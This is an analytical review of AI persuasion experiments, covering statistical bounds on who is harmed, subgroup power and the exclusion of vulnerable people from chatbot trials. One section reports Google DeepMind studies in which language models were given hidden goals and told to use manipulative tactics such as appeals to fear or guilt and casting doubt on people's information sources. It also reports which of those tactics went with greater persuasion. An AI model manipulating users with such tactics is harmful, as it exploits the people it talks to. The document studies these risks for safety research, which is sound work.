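Some outcomes either happen or do not, such as losing money to a scam or stopping a medicine. Suppose that in a very large experiment, the bad outcome occurs in 12% of treated people and 10% of untreated people. The treatment then harmed at least 2% of people, and possibly more.

There are four kinds of people. Some would have the bad outcome either way and some would never have it. The treatment harms those who would have it only if treated, and helps those who would have it only if untreated. The 12% consists of the harmed and those who would have the bad outcome either way, while the 10% consists of the helped and, again, those who would have it either way. All of these combinations fit the data:

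| | Bad outcome either way | Harmed | Helped | Never a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 10% | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| In between | 5% | 7% | 5% | 83% |
| Most harmed | 0% | 12% | 10% | 78% |

So the treatment harmed between 2% and 12% of people. If p₁ is the rate of the bad outcome with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, the general rule is

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

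These are Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, an older result in probability about how much two events can overlap when we know only how likely each one is. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applied them to experiments and proved that this information alone cannot give tighter bounds, even with unlimited participants. He argues that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'". In his example, each version of a website gets clicks from half the users who see it. The change might have affected no one, or it might have made half the users click and stopped the other half from clicking.

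For the patients under 25 in the antidepressant trials, the rates were about 13 per 1,000 on the drugs and 8 per 1,000 on placebo, so the drugs harmed between 5 and 13 of every 1,000. (The earlier illustration of 15 cases caused and 10 prevented is therefore slightly too large.)

One way researchers can narrow the range is to apply the bounds separately to groups with different recorded traits. Suppose half of the people in the 12% and 10% example are young, and the bad outcome occurs in 20% of them with treatment and 10% without. Among the older half, it occurs in 4% with treatment and 10% without. Then the treatment harmed at least 10% of the young, which is at least 5% of everybody. The upper limit is still 12%, because the treatment harmed at most 20% of the young and 4% of the older half, which averages to 12%.

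Researchers can also assume that people who would have the bad outcome without treatment are more likely than others to have it with treatment. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) takes this approach by limiting the correlation between the two potential outcomes, on the grounds that the extreme ends of the range require implausible patterns. In the 12% and 10% example, assuming only that the correlation is above zero lowers the upper limit to 10.8%, while assuming it is at least 0.5 lowers the limit to about 6%. Researchers can't determine the true correlation from the data.

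The range shrinks to a single number if the bad outcome never happens without the treatment. If nobody in the control group sends money to a person the chatbot made up, then the chatbot harmed everyone in the treatment group who does. This is a good reason to measure specific harms that only a chatbot could cause, as well as general ones such as low mood, which has many causes.

### How many participants it takes

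Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With N participants, half of them treated, and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N.

To see whether a group is affected differently, researchers subtract the effect among everyone else from the effect in the group. If the group's share of the sample is p, the two estimates have standard errors of 2σ/√(pN) and 2σ/√((1 − p)N). Combining them gives

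standard error of the difference = (2σ/√N) / √(p(1 − p))

This is the standard error of the average effect divided by √(p(1 − p)). When p is one half, it is twice as large. When p is 0.01, it is ten times as large. Suppose σ is 25 and the chatbot moves the group by 10 points more than it moves everyone else. The number of participants needed for 80% power is then 196 / (p(1 − p)):

| Group's share of the sample | Participants needed | Of whom in the group |
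|---|---|---|
| 50% | 784 | 392 |
| 10% | 2,178 | 218 |
| 5% | 4,126 | 206 |
| 1% | about 19,800 | 198 |
| 0.1% | about 196,000 | 196 |

When a group makes up 10% or less of the population, a study needs about 200 of its members. Researchers who recruit at random have to go through thousands of people to find that many, so some recruit members of the group specifically.

Researchers can also reduce σ by asking for people's views before the conversation and adjusting for the answers. Lin and colleagues did this in their American experiment, and their standard errors imply a σ of about 10.5 points. With that value, detecting the extra 10 points in a group of 1% would take about 3,500 people instead of 19,800.

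Very large effects are easier to detect, provided that researchers have recorded the trait that identifies the people most affected. If a chatbot moves 1% of people by 40 points and everyone else by 2, and researchers know who is in the 1%, an experiment with 2,000 people has roughly a 90% chance of detecting the difference between the two groups. That figure is rough because only about ten people from the 1% would talk to the chatbot. Researchers who looked only at the average effect would miss the difference, because an experiment of this size could not distinguish the actual average of 2.38 from 2.

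*Fool's gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial*, a paper on cancer drugs, simulates a 668-patient trial of a drug that makes a tenth of the patients survive five times as long. The result isn't statistically significant. A drug that extends everyone's survival by a third produces a significant result, although it adds fewer years of life in total. Trials that test only for an average effect are better at detecting small changes in everyone than large changes in a few people, and safety studies that test only for average harm have the same bias.

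The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) gives a well-known rule of thumb for less extreme cases in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. He assumes that the effect differs between two halves of a sample by half the average effect. For example, the effect might be 25 in one half and 15 in the other, so the average is 20 and the difference is 10. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the average, so the difference is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4², or 16, times as many people to estimate the difference with the same relative precision as the average effect.

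A study with 80% power to detect the average effect therefore has only 10% power to detect this difference. If it does find a significant difference, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large. Gelman (2023) stresses that the factor of 16 depends on how unequal the effects are. If they are 30 and 10, researchers need only four times as many people as they would to estimate the average, and if they are 40 and 0, they need no more.

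### False subgroups

Studies too small for the comparisons they make can also produce false findings, especially when researchers make many comparisons. Lin and colleagues recorded 19 traits in their Canadian experiment. If none of these traits affected persuasion and researchers ran an independent test of each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%.

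The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 19 tests each needs a p-value below 0.0026. This also makes real differences harder to find, and raises the number of participants needed in the example from 19,800 to about 37,000. Lin and colleagues instead report q-values, which control the proportion of false results among reported findings. This is less strict, but reasonable when the aim is to produce leads for later studies to check.

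Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if researchers count every comparison they made. Gelman describes how researchers who fail to find a main effect can look for an interaction to report instead. In one of his examples, a study claimed that men's arm size affects their political attitudes, but the effect appeared only when the researchers took account of the social and economic status of the men's parents. Another common mistake, described on the blog Data Colada, is to infer that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose a chatbot moves lonely people by 6 points and everyone else by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first result is significant, but the difference of 2 points has a standard error of about 3.5 and could easily be due to chance.

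Medical journals and the FDA require researchers to name their subgroups in advance. Economists are less strict. Chernozhukov and colleagues looked at 189 trials in leading economics journals and found that 40% reported at least one subgroup analysis. They see the benefit of naming subgroups in advance, but argue that it throws away much of the data that researchers now collect. Researchers can keep that benefit and still use the data by searching one part of it for vulnerable groups and testing what they find on the rest. Lin and colleagues did this with causal forests, though a rare group may then be too small to find in one part and to test in the other.

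### From a sample to a population

Even when researchers know how an effect varies within their sample, the average applies to a wider population only if the sample has the same mix of people. If the mix differs, they can reweight the sample. They divide each group's share of the population by its share of the sample, and count each participant in that group that many times.

For example, people under 25 made up only 9.6% of participants in the pooled antidepressant trials. Suppose that 30% of a country's antidepressant users were under 25, 60% were 25 to 64, and 10% were older. To match that population, each participant under 25 would count about 3.1 times, each one aged 25 to 64 about 0.73 times, and each older one about 1.2 times. Because the trials found extra cases of suicidality only among the youngest, the new weights would change the overall difference from about 1.2 fewer cases per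 1,000 to almost zero.

This requires positivity, meaning that every kind of person to whom researchers apply the result had some chance of being in the study. If a study admits only adults, the weight for fourteen-year-olds is undefined, because it divides their share of users by their share of the study, which is zero. Researchers can still assume that fourteen-year-olds respond like eighteen-year-olds, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. Broad categories can hide the problem. A study whose youngest age group is "under 25" might include nobody under 18, and its weights would still look normal.

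Reweighting also works badly when a group is present but very rare. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users are severely lonely, but only two of a study's 2,000 participants are. Each of those two would count 50 times, and the weighted average would be about as precise as an unweighted one from 590 people. If one of the two talked to the chatbot and the other didn't, the estimate for severely lonely users would come from comparing just those two people.

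Researchers also can't reweight by a trait they never measured. Suppose a chatbot moves severely lonely people by 20 points and everyone else by 2, and that severely lonely people are 5% of users but only 1% of study participants. The average effect is 2.9 points among users but about 2.2 among participants. If the researchers recorded only age, sex and education, and loneliness is unrelated to these, weighting by all three will still give about 2.2. The weighted sample would match the users on every trait the researchers recorded, so they couldn't detect the error from their data.

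## Do AI persuasion experiments find that some people are moved much more than others?

Several very large experiments on AI persuasion had enough participants to detect differences between broad groups of adults, but the researchers mostly compared models, prompts and topics. The few comparisons between kinds of people show modest or uncertain differences, and none of the researchers report measuring loneliness, distress or cognitive impairment.

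### How far people moved on average

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, with 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds, and everyone rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to a model ended about 9.4 points closer to its position than a control group did.

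A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect on average. That average would be the same if everyone kept about two-fifths of their change or if two-fifths of people kept all of it and the rest went back to their old views.

Lin and colleagues, who ran the experiment on the 2024 US election, ran similar ones on elections in Canada and Poland and on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. They compared people who had talked to a model arguing for one side with people who had talked to a model arguing for the other:

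| Experiment | Participants | Gap between the two groups, in points out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The Canadian and American gaps are not comparable with the 9.4 points in the British experiment, because they measure the difference between two groups that the models pushed in opposite directions. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap, or 5 points in Canada and less than 1.5 in the United States.

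The gap on psychedelics was almost eight times the gap in the US election. One likely reason is that most Americans already knew a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. Much of the gap also seems to come from the information the models provide. When Lin and colleagues told the models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland.

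Results vary a lot between AI persuasion studies, but this doesn't show that some people are easier to persuade than others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines studies that compared models with human persuaders, and reports a negligible average difference between the two. It also reports an I² of 76%, which means that about three-quarters of the variation in results comes from differences between the studies rather than chance. Those differences could be in the models, topics or designs as well as in the participants.

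### Which people moved more

How far participants moved depended most clearly on what they thought beforehand. In the British experiment, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, compared with 9.4 among all participants. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training methods would have an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among those who initially disagreed.

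People who disagree have more room to move, however. Suppose a conversation takes everyone a fifth of the way from their starting point to full agreement on a 100-point scale. Someone who starts at 20 moves 16 points and someone who starts at 70 moves 6, although both respond to the model in the same way. A larger effect on opponents is therefore weak evidence that they are more susceptible to persuasion.

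Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the models in the election experiments were also better at winning over opponents than at firming up supporters. The gap between the two groups hardly depended on whom people had supported. In the United States, it was 0.8 points wider for each standard deviation by which people had leaned towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, it didn't differ significantly. This makes sense if both sides have similar room to move, since a Trump supporter can move a long way towards Harris but only a little further towards Trump, and the reverse is true of a Harris supporter.

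The Massachusetts experiment found a larger difference. Among 99 strong opponents of legalising psychedelics, those who talked to a model ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who did not. Among 209 strong supporters, the conversation lowered support by 5.6 points. The 9.2-point gap has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Even if the gap is real, it may have arisen because the arguments for legalisation were better than those against it, not because opponents were easier to persuade.

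### Trust in AI and age

Lin and colleagues also used causal forests, the algorithm that looks for groups with unusually large or small effects. In Canada, the forest relied most on people's general trust in AI, and those who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland, it relied most on age, and older people were persuaded less. Lin and colleagues present both results as exploratory.

There are several reasons to treat them only as leads. Lin and colleagues scored each trait by how often the forest used it to divide people, and called a trait important if it scored above the average. Some trait will nearly always score above average, even if the effect is the same for everyone. Traits with many possible values, such as age, can also score higher than yes-or-no traits because they give the forest more places to divide people. If a trait ranks first in one country but not in the other,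 the difference may be due to something about that election or to chance.

The forests were also fitted to data from few people. The Canadian one used only the 766 participants who talked to a model that was free to use facts, and the standard error of the average effect in that group was about 1.3 points. By the formula for the precision of subgroup comparisons, even a direct test would reliably detect a difference between two equal halves of the group only if it was at least about 7 points. For a trait that 5% of people share, the difference would have to be about 16.5 points, which means the model would have to move those people by about 26 points and everyone else by about 9. Smaller differences could easily go unnoticed, although many of them would matter.

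The forests could use 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland. Most were political or demographic, such as party sympathies, income, education and belief in God. None measured loneliness, distress or cognitive ability, and education is at best a rough proxy for cognitive ability. The data would have described a bereaved participant, or one with early dementia, only by traits such as age and income.

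The age result goes against the common assumption that older people are easier to manipulate. But the older participants had signed up for online studies and could hold a written conversation about an election, so they are probably a poor guide to older people with memory problems.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), AI persuaded participants less after they spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The training also improved their knowledge of AI, but neither self-reported knowledge nor trust in AI explained why they had become harder to persuade. So susceptibility can change within minutes, and asking people about trust may not reveal everything that changes it. This doesn't contradict the Canadian result, because trust could still predict who is easy to persuade even if the training worked in some other way.

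Knowledge of the topic may also explain why some people are moved more than others. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study of deceptive arguments written by language models, whose effects varied with people's prior views, their knowledge of the topic and how much it involved them. A role for knowledge fits the large gap on psychedelics and the small one on Harris and Trump. If the pattern holds generally, people who know little about a subject may be easier to persuade about it, whether or not they belong to a vulnerable group.

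In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee suggested expanding the sample to show whether some groups are more susceptible than others. Hackenburg and colleagues had by far the most participants for such a test, and they recorded traits including age, gender, education, political knowledge and trust in AI. Their supplement has no section on whether the effect differed by any of these traits, but they could use their existing data to check the Canadian result on trust in AI.

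### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

The models in the political experiments argued openly, and participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This warning may most help people who would not otherwise have noticed the persuasion, which could make effects look more equal across people than they would be in ordinary use.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing manipulation, because they gave their models hidden goals. They told one version to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. They gave the other the same hidden goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

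The topics were public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of one. In the policy studies, they could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.

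The table compares people who talked to the model when it had manipulative instructions with people who read cards with one-sided arguments. "Changed sides" covers only participants who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Topic | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides after model | Odds ratio | Committed money after cards | Committed money after model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
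| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 2.10 | 12% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 3.44 | 52% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 1.42 | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

All the effects on changing sides were statistically significant, but the only significant effect on money was in finance. In policy and finance, the version without manipulative instructions did nearly as well as the version with them. In health, it was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already held. Participants found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health. The health cards also looked like reviews from ordinary users, which may have made them more convincing.

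In the finance studies, 65% of participants who initially disagreed with the model switched sides after talking to it, while 35% switched after reading the cards. The model must therefore have changed the side of at least 30% of those who initially disagreed and, by the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, could have done so for as many as 65%. The other 35% did not change sides after talking to it. This difference in who switched could arise even if everyone were equally susceptible. If the model moved everyone by 20 points, someone who started at 40 would cross the midpoint and change sides, but someone who started at 10 would not.

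Akbulut and colleagues report large differences between countries. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies, but their existing views strengthened less often. British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another. But these tests don't show that the model affected people in India differently, because they combine participants who talked to a model with those who read the cards. Suppose that 40% of people in one country and 30% in another sign petitions, whatever they have just read. With enough participants, this test would find a significant difference between the countries, even though the model had no effect in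 either. The relevant test is an interaction, a test of whether the difference between the model and the cards varies by country.

Akbulut and colleagues don't report effects by individual traits either. After the conversation, they asked participants about their knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, as well as their financial knowledge and appetite for risk in the finance studies and their interest in their own health in the health studies. But a persuasive chat about investing could change how willing people say they are to take risks, so the answers may partly reflect the model's influence. To use such traits as moderators, researchers need to measure them before the conversation.

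In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions changed about as many minds. People were less likely to move towards the model's position if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the model attacked an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information.

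These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the individual tactics. The model might have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The correlations also describe participants as a whole, so a negative correlation for fear could mean that the tactic puts everyone off, or that it works very well on a few anxious people and puts off the rest.

### The case that persuasion moves people by similar amounts

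Many political scientists would not be surprised that these experiments found so few large differences. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that new information shifts political attitudes largely regardless of people's starting beliefs or demographics. One source is political scientist Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), whose title refers to the idea that groups who disagree both move in the direction of the information by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same.

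In a 2020 paper, Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck analyzed 59 experiments with political advertising. According to the paper's title, the effects are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". If there were a fixed group of highly persuadable voters, that many experiments should have had a good chance of finding signs of it.

The AI experiments provide some further evidence that persuasive effects are similar across demographic groups. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their British sample to match the census by age, sex and education, and their main results hardly changed. The reweighting would have changed the results if, for example, young people had been persuaded much more than old people and were overrepresented in the sample. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that effects measured on crowd workers correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative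 surveys.

Hackenburg and colleagues base their main argument on tests of personalisation. They gave some models a participant's initial rating and written explanation, sometimes with details such as age, party and trust in AI, and they also trained some models on such information. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. In the Polish experiment, the gap was 1.6 points smaller when the models did not personalise their arguments, which was well within the margin of error. Personalisation can only help if people respond differently to different messages, so they see their result as support for theories in which people differ little.

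### What personalisation can and can't reveal

This argument works for one kind of difference but not for another. Let i stand for a person and m for a message. The effect of the message on the person can then be written as

effect = average + aᵢ + bₘ + cᵢₘ

Here aᵢ is how easy the person is to persuade in general, bₘ is how strong the message is in general, and cᵢₘ is how well this message suits this person. Choosing the right message for each person can only make use of cᵢₘ. An invented example shows why this matters:

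| | Effect of a message with facts | Effect of a message with a story |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely person | 20 | 16 |
| Other person | 8 | 4 |

Facts work better for both people, so a model gains nothing from knowing which of them is lonely, even though the lonely person moves two and a half times as far. A small benefit from personalisation suggests that cᵢₘ is small or that current models are bad at using it, but it is not evidence about aᵢ. Concentrated harm through greater susceptibility requires only that aᵢ is large for a few people.

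### How far each side's evidence reaches

The evidence that persuasion affects different groups similarly is strong, but it comes mostly from studies of political attitudes among adults who choose to take part in surveys, and it compares people by broad traits such as age, education and party. Anyone who claims that a particular large group of voters is several times easier to persuade than the rest would need good evidence.

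The evidence is much weaker for small groups, because they barely change the average for a whole age or education group. Researchers who never asked about loneliness also could not compare lonely people with others. Large surveys must include many lonely adults and some in distress, but nobody would have noticed even if these people had been persuaded much more than others.

Small average effects also make differences between people hard to detect. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. If an advertisement moved one group by 0.4 points and another by 1.2, the second group would be three times as persuadable, but most experiments would be too small to detect the difference. Conversations with AI can move opinions by 10 points or more, so differences between people could be larger.

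Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't show that none exists. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the rates at which five models persuaded people ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%, but no difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the US election experiment, the pro-Harris model made people 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris. This effect did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.0 to 1.7. The data are compatible both with equal effects and with an effect about twice as large on one side as on the other.

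The kind of influence matters too. A model that changes people's minds about rail funding by listing facts may well affect most of them similarly, because most people can follow the facts. There is less reason to expect this of a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty about logging off, or that has been someone's main company for months. None of these experiments tested a relationship like that. Most participants had a single short conversation about a topic the researchers chose. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings still to be studied.

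The evidence that some people are moved much more than others is also limited. Differences by starting opinion may come from the rating scale, differences by trust in AI and age come from small exploratory analyses, and differences by country don't isolate the effect of AI. None of these experiments has identified a small group of adults whom AI moves far more than everyone else. People who believe such a group exists have to rely on studies of vulnerable users or on reasoning about how manipulation works.

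A single conversation about politics will probably shift a lonely adult's views about as much as anyone else's, though the shift could perhaps be twice or half as large. These experiments give no basis for predicting the effect of manipulation that exploits loneliness or distress over many conversations.

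## Who is missing from the samples, and what part do ethics boards play?

Few people with severe vulnerabilities end up in the data from AI experiments, and ethics boards are responsible for only part of this. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, is a committee that must approve research on people. Researchers choose where to recruit, write most of the exclusion criteria (rules set in advance that bar certain people), and decide what participants must do to stay in the study. Each of these choices excludes vulnerable people, often unintentionally.

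### Who could take part in five studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, websites where people do small tasks for pay. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by MIT and OpenAI that also recruited online. Participants used one of several versions of ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks.

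The other three studies tested chatbots built to support people's mental health. Researchers at Dartmouth ran a randomised trial of Therabot. *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's public registration, lists the entry rules. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience*, compared a version of the chatbot Woebot that used generative AI with one that followed fixed rules. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, followed users of the chatbot Ash for ten weeks, with no comparison group.

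| Study | Where participants came from | Age | Other requirements | Who could not take part | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind manipulation studies | Crowd-working platforms in Britain, the United States and India | No limit stated | None stated | No criteria stated | 10,101 |
| MIT and OpenAI trial | CloudResearch, an American online panel | Over 18 | Fluent English | No health criteria, but researchers removed people who missed tasks or surveys | 2,539 enrolled, 981 completed |
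| Therabot trial | Online advertisements | 18 and over | Symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder | People in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | 210 |
| Woebot trial | Patient databases, primary care networks and social media | 18 and over | Smartphone, written English, US residence | People with a suicidal plan or intent, or an attempt in the past 12 months | 160 |
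| Ash study | Advertisements on Meta's platforms | 18 to 85 | English, US residence, internet or smartphone, at least moderate depression or anxiety | People with a psychotic disorder, severe addiction, active suicidal thoughts, or a medical or neurological condition that better explained their symptoms | 1,808 records reviewed, 305 analysed |

The studies that tested chatbots meant for people in distress had the strictest health criteria, so their results describe people who are unwell but not in the greatest danger. The DeepMind and MIT studies turned nobody away for being ill, so some of their participants must have been depressed or bereaved, or had early memory problems.

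The wording of a criterion can also affect who is excluded. The Therabot registration bars people "currently being treated" for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or psychosis. Read literally, this would admit a suicidal person who has never seen a doctor but exclude one who is seeing a psychiatrist for it. The researchers probably didn't intend this, since they planned to measure suicidality with a standard questionnaire.

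### Recruitment

The major crowd-working platforms admit only adults, so studies that recruit there exclude minors by default. Workers also need a computer or phone, an account, a way to receive payment, and enough confidence to do written tasks for strangers. Few people with moderate dementia have all of these. Someone in a manic episode or suicidal crisis may have them all but is unlikely to sign up for a survey at that time.

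Advertisements reach a different set of people. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary of the published Therabot paper, reports that the researchers recruited through a national campaign on Meta's platforms. People who respond to an advertisement for a mental health chatbot use social media, have noticed that something is wrong, and are willing to try software. Women made up 82% of the Ash sample.

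Recruiting through a clinic avoids some of these filters. In *User-Friendly Chatbot to Mitigate the Psychological Stress of Older Adults*, researchers invited a hospital's psychiatric outpatients, some of them 65 or older, to try a chatbot during the COVID-19 pandemic. But all the participants could read and regularly used a mobile phone, and none had experienced suicidal thoughts in the three months before the study.

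Researchers inside a company can skip recruitment and study the people who already use its product. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar states. Nobody had to volunteer, pass a health check or finish a task, so the data could include people whom no trial would accept. However, the study covered only conversations in English. An accompanying survey appeared as an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, although the voice feature under study was at first available only on phones. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to answer may differ from those who did not.

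### Checks and dropout

Many online experimenters test whether participants are paying attention and understand the task. In the DeepMind finance studies, people took a quiz before deciding whether to invest a bonus. One question asked how much they would receive in total if they invested a dollar and the fund returned 3%. To answer, they had to know that the investment grew only if the return was above 5%, and add a separate guaranteed payment.

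Comprehension quizzes make sense, since the choices of someone who has misunderstood the task mean little. But if researchers drop everyone who fails, they also drop people with impaired memory or reasoning, who may be the easiest to mislead about money. Poor concentration is a symptom of depression, so attention checks will remove some depressed people along with careless participants.

Protections for participants can depend on the same abilities. The DeepMind researchers misled people about several things, including the existence of the funds and campaign groups. At the end, they explained this in a video and a written text, followed by a compulsory quiz. A participant who forgot the explanation by the next morning might still believe the model's claims.

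Many people don't finish longer studies. Only 39% of those who enrolled in the MIT and OpenAI trial completed it. The researchers removed people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, or took more than 72 hours to return a survey. These requirements are reasonable for a study of daily use, but a person having a bad week could easily fail to meet them.

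Fang and colleagues do not report how many of the people who dropped out were in distress. Suppose that 10% of those who enrolled were in serious distress, and that 20% of them finished, compared with 40% of everyone else. About 38% would finish overall, close to the study's actual completion rate, but the share in serious distress would fall from 10% to about 5%.

Dropout is a bigger problem if the chatbot causes it. The 305 people in the Ash analysis had to have completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so anyone who was upset enough by the chatbot to delete it in the first week would have been left out. The study gives evidence that the chatbot helped many of those who stayed, but its title, which describes mental health AI as safe, goes further than a sample chosen this way can support. Even among these users, the system flagged 76 sessions for risk, about 1% of the total, so the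 screening had not removed everyone who might need urgent help. Clinicians reviewed each of these sessions and confirmed that the chatbot had pointed the user to a crisis line or emergency service.

When a study loses vulnerable people at several stages, the losses multiply. Suppose a vulnerable group makes up 5% of a chatbot's users, and a study loses people through its recruitment source, language requirement, exclusion criteria, quiz and weeks of follow-up. If half of the vulnerable people and four-fifths of the others get through each of these five stages, about 3% of the vulnerable people and 33% of the others reach the analysis. The vulnerable group then makes up about 0.5% of the final sample, or ten people in 2,000. Reweighting cannot repair this, because it only counts those ten people more heavily.

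A review can leave out people even if trials included them, so its readers don't learn what happened to any who took part. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, which pools trials of chatbots for depression and anxiety, excludes children under 14, people at risk of suicide, and people with psychotic disorders, severe cognitive impairment or dementia. It cites guardian consent and other ethical restrictions as the reason for excluding children. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, has no such exclusions. It looked for every study that measured the effect of a generative chatbot on mental health, found 26, and noted a lack of research on young children and older adults.

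### Crowd workers are often depressed

Online samples can, however, overrepresent people with depression. In *The Turker Blues*, Ophir, Sisso and colleagues (2020) analysed two samples of more than 2,000 workers each from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowd-working platform. Even after they removed inattentive and fake respondents, major depression was 1.6 to 3.6 times as common as in the general population. Differences in factors such as age, income, health and exercise accounted for about half of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

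Loneliness is also common in these samples, although there is less evidence that crowd workers are lonelier than other people. When the MIT and OpenAI trial began, the average loneliness score was 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one participant in six (some 150 people) scored 3 or more.

If depressed people were much easier to persuade than others, experiments on crowd workers would therefore tend to overstate the average effect on the public. This is a good argument against the claim that published averages are too low because the samples contain only robust people. For milder depression and loneliness, the main problem is that persuasion researchers seldom ask about them. A short questionnaire before the conversation would fix this with little extra work.

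The argument doesn't extend to severe conditions. Findings from depressed people who can do online tasks for an hour probably don't generalize well to those who can't get out of bed, and the crowd-work data has no group comparable to children or people with dementia.

Ophir and colleagues also found that careless and fake respondents raised the apparent rate of depression by 18.5% to 27.5%, because people who click at random often tick symptoms. Researchers who drop attention checks to keep depressed participants will therefore also keep people who only look depressed. They could instead report results both with and without the people who failed the checks.

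### How often trials exclude people

*Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on how often trials exclude suicidal people. It reviewed 212 randomised trials, published between 2005 and 2024, of digital programmes that used cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, anxiety and related disorders. Of these, 163 (77%) excluded people for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The share hardly changed between the first decade (80%) and the second (75%).

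In 88 of the 163 trials, researchers did not report how many people they had turned away, and in 100 they left out the questionnaire they had used, the score that led to exclusion, or both. Reporting may be getting worse, as the share of these trials that did not name the questionnaire rose from 8% in 2005–2014 to 24% in 2015–2024.

Many trials relied on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose last item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Someone who sometimes wishes not to wake up and someone with a suicide plan can both answer yes. Excluding everyone who does so removes far more people than safety requires, especially in a study of depression, where such thoughts are a common symptom. Jaroszewski and colleagues recommend using questionnaires designed to measure suicidality, repeating them during the trial, justifying the cut-off in advance, and reporting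 all of this.

Drug research has the same gap. Healio's *Antidepressant trials often exclude individuals with suicidality* (2020) reports on a review by Iltis and colleagues of the trials that companies used to get antidepressants approved in the United States. The reviewers argue that doctors treating suicidal patients should ideally choose drugs with evidence of an effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which trials that exclude suicidal people can't provide.

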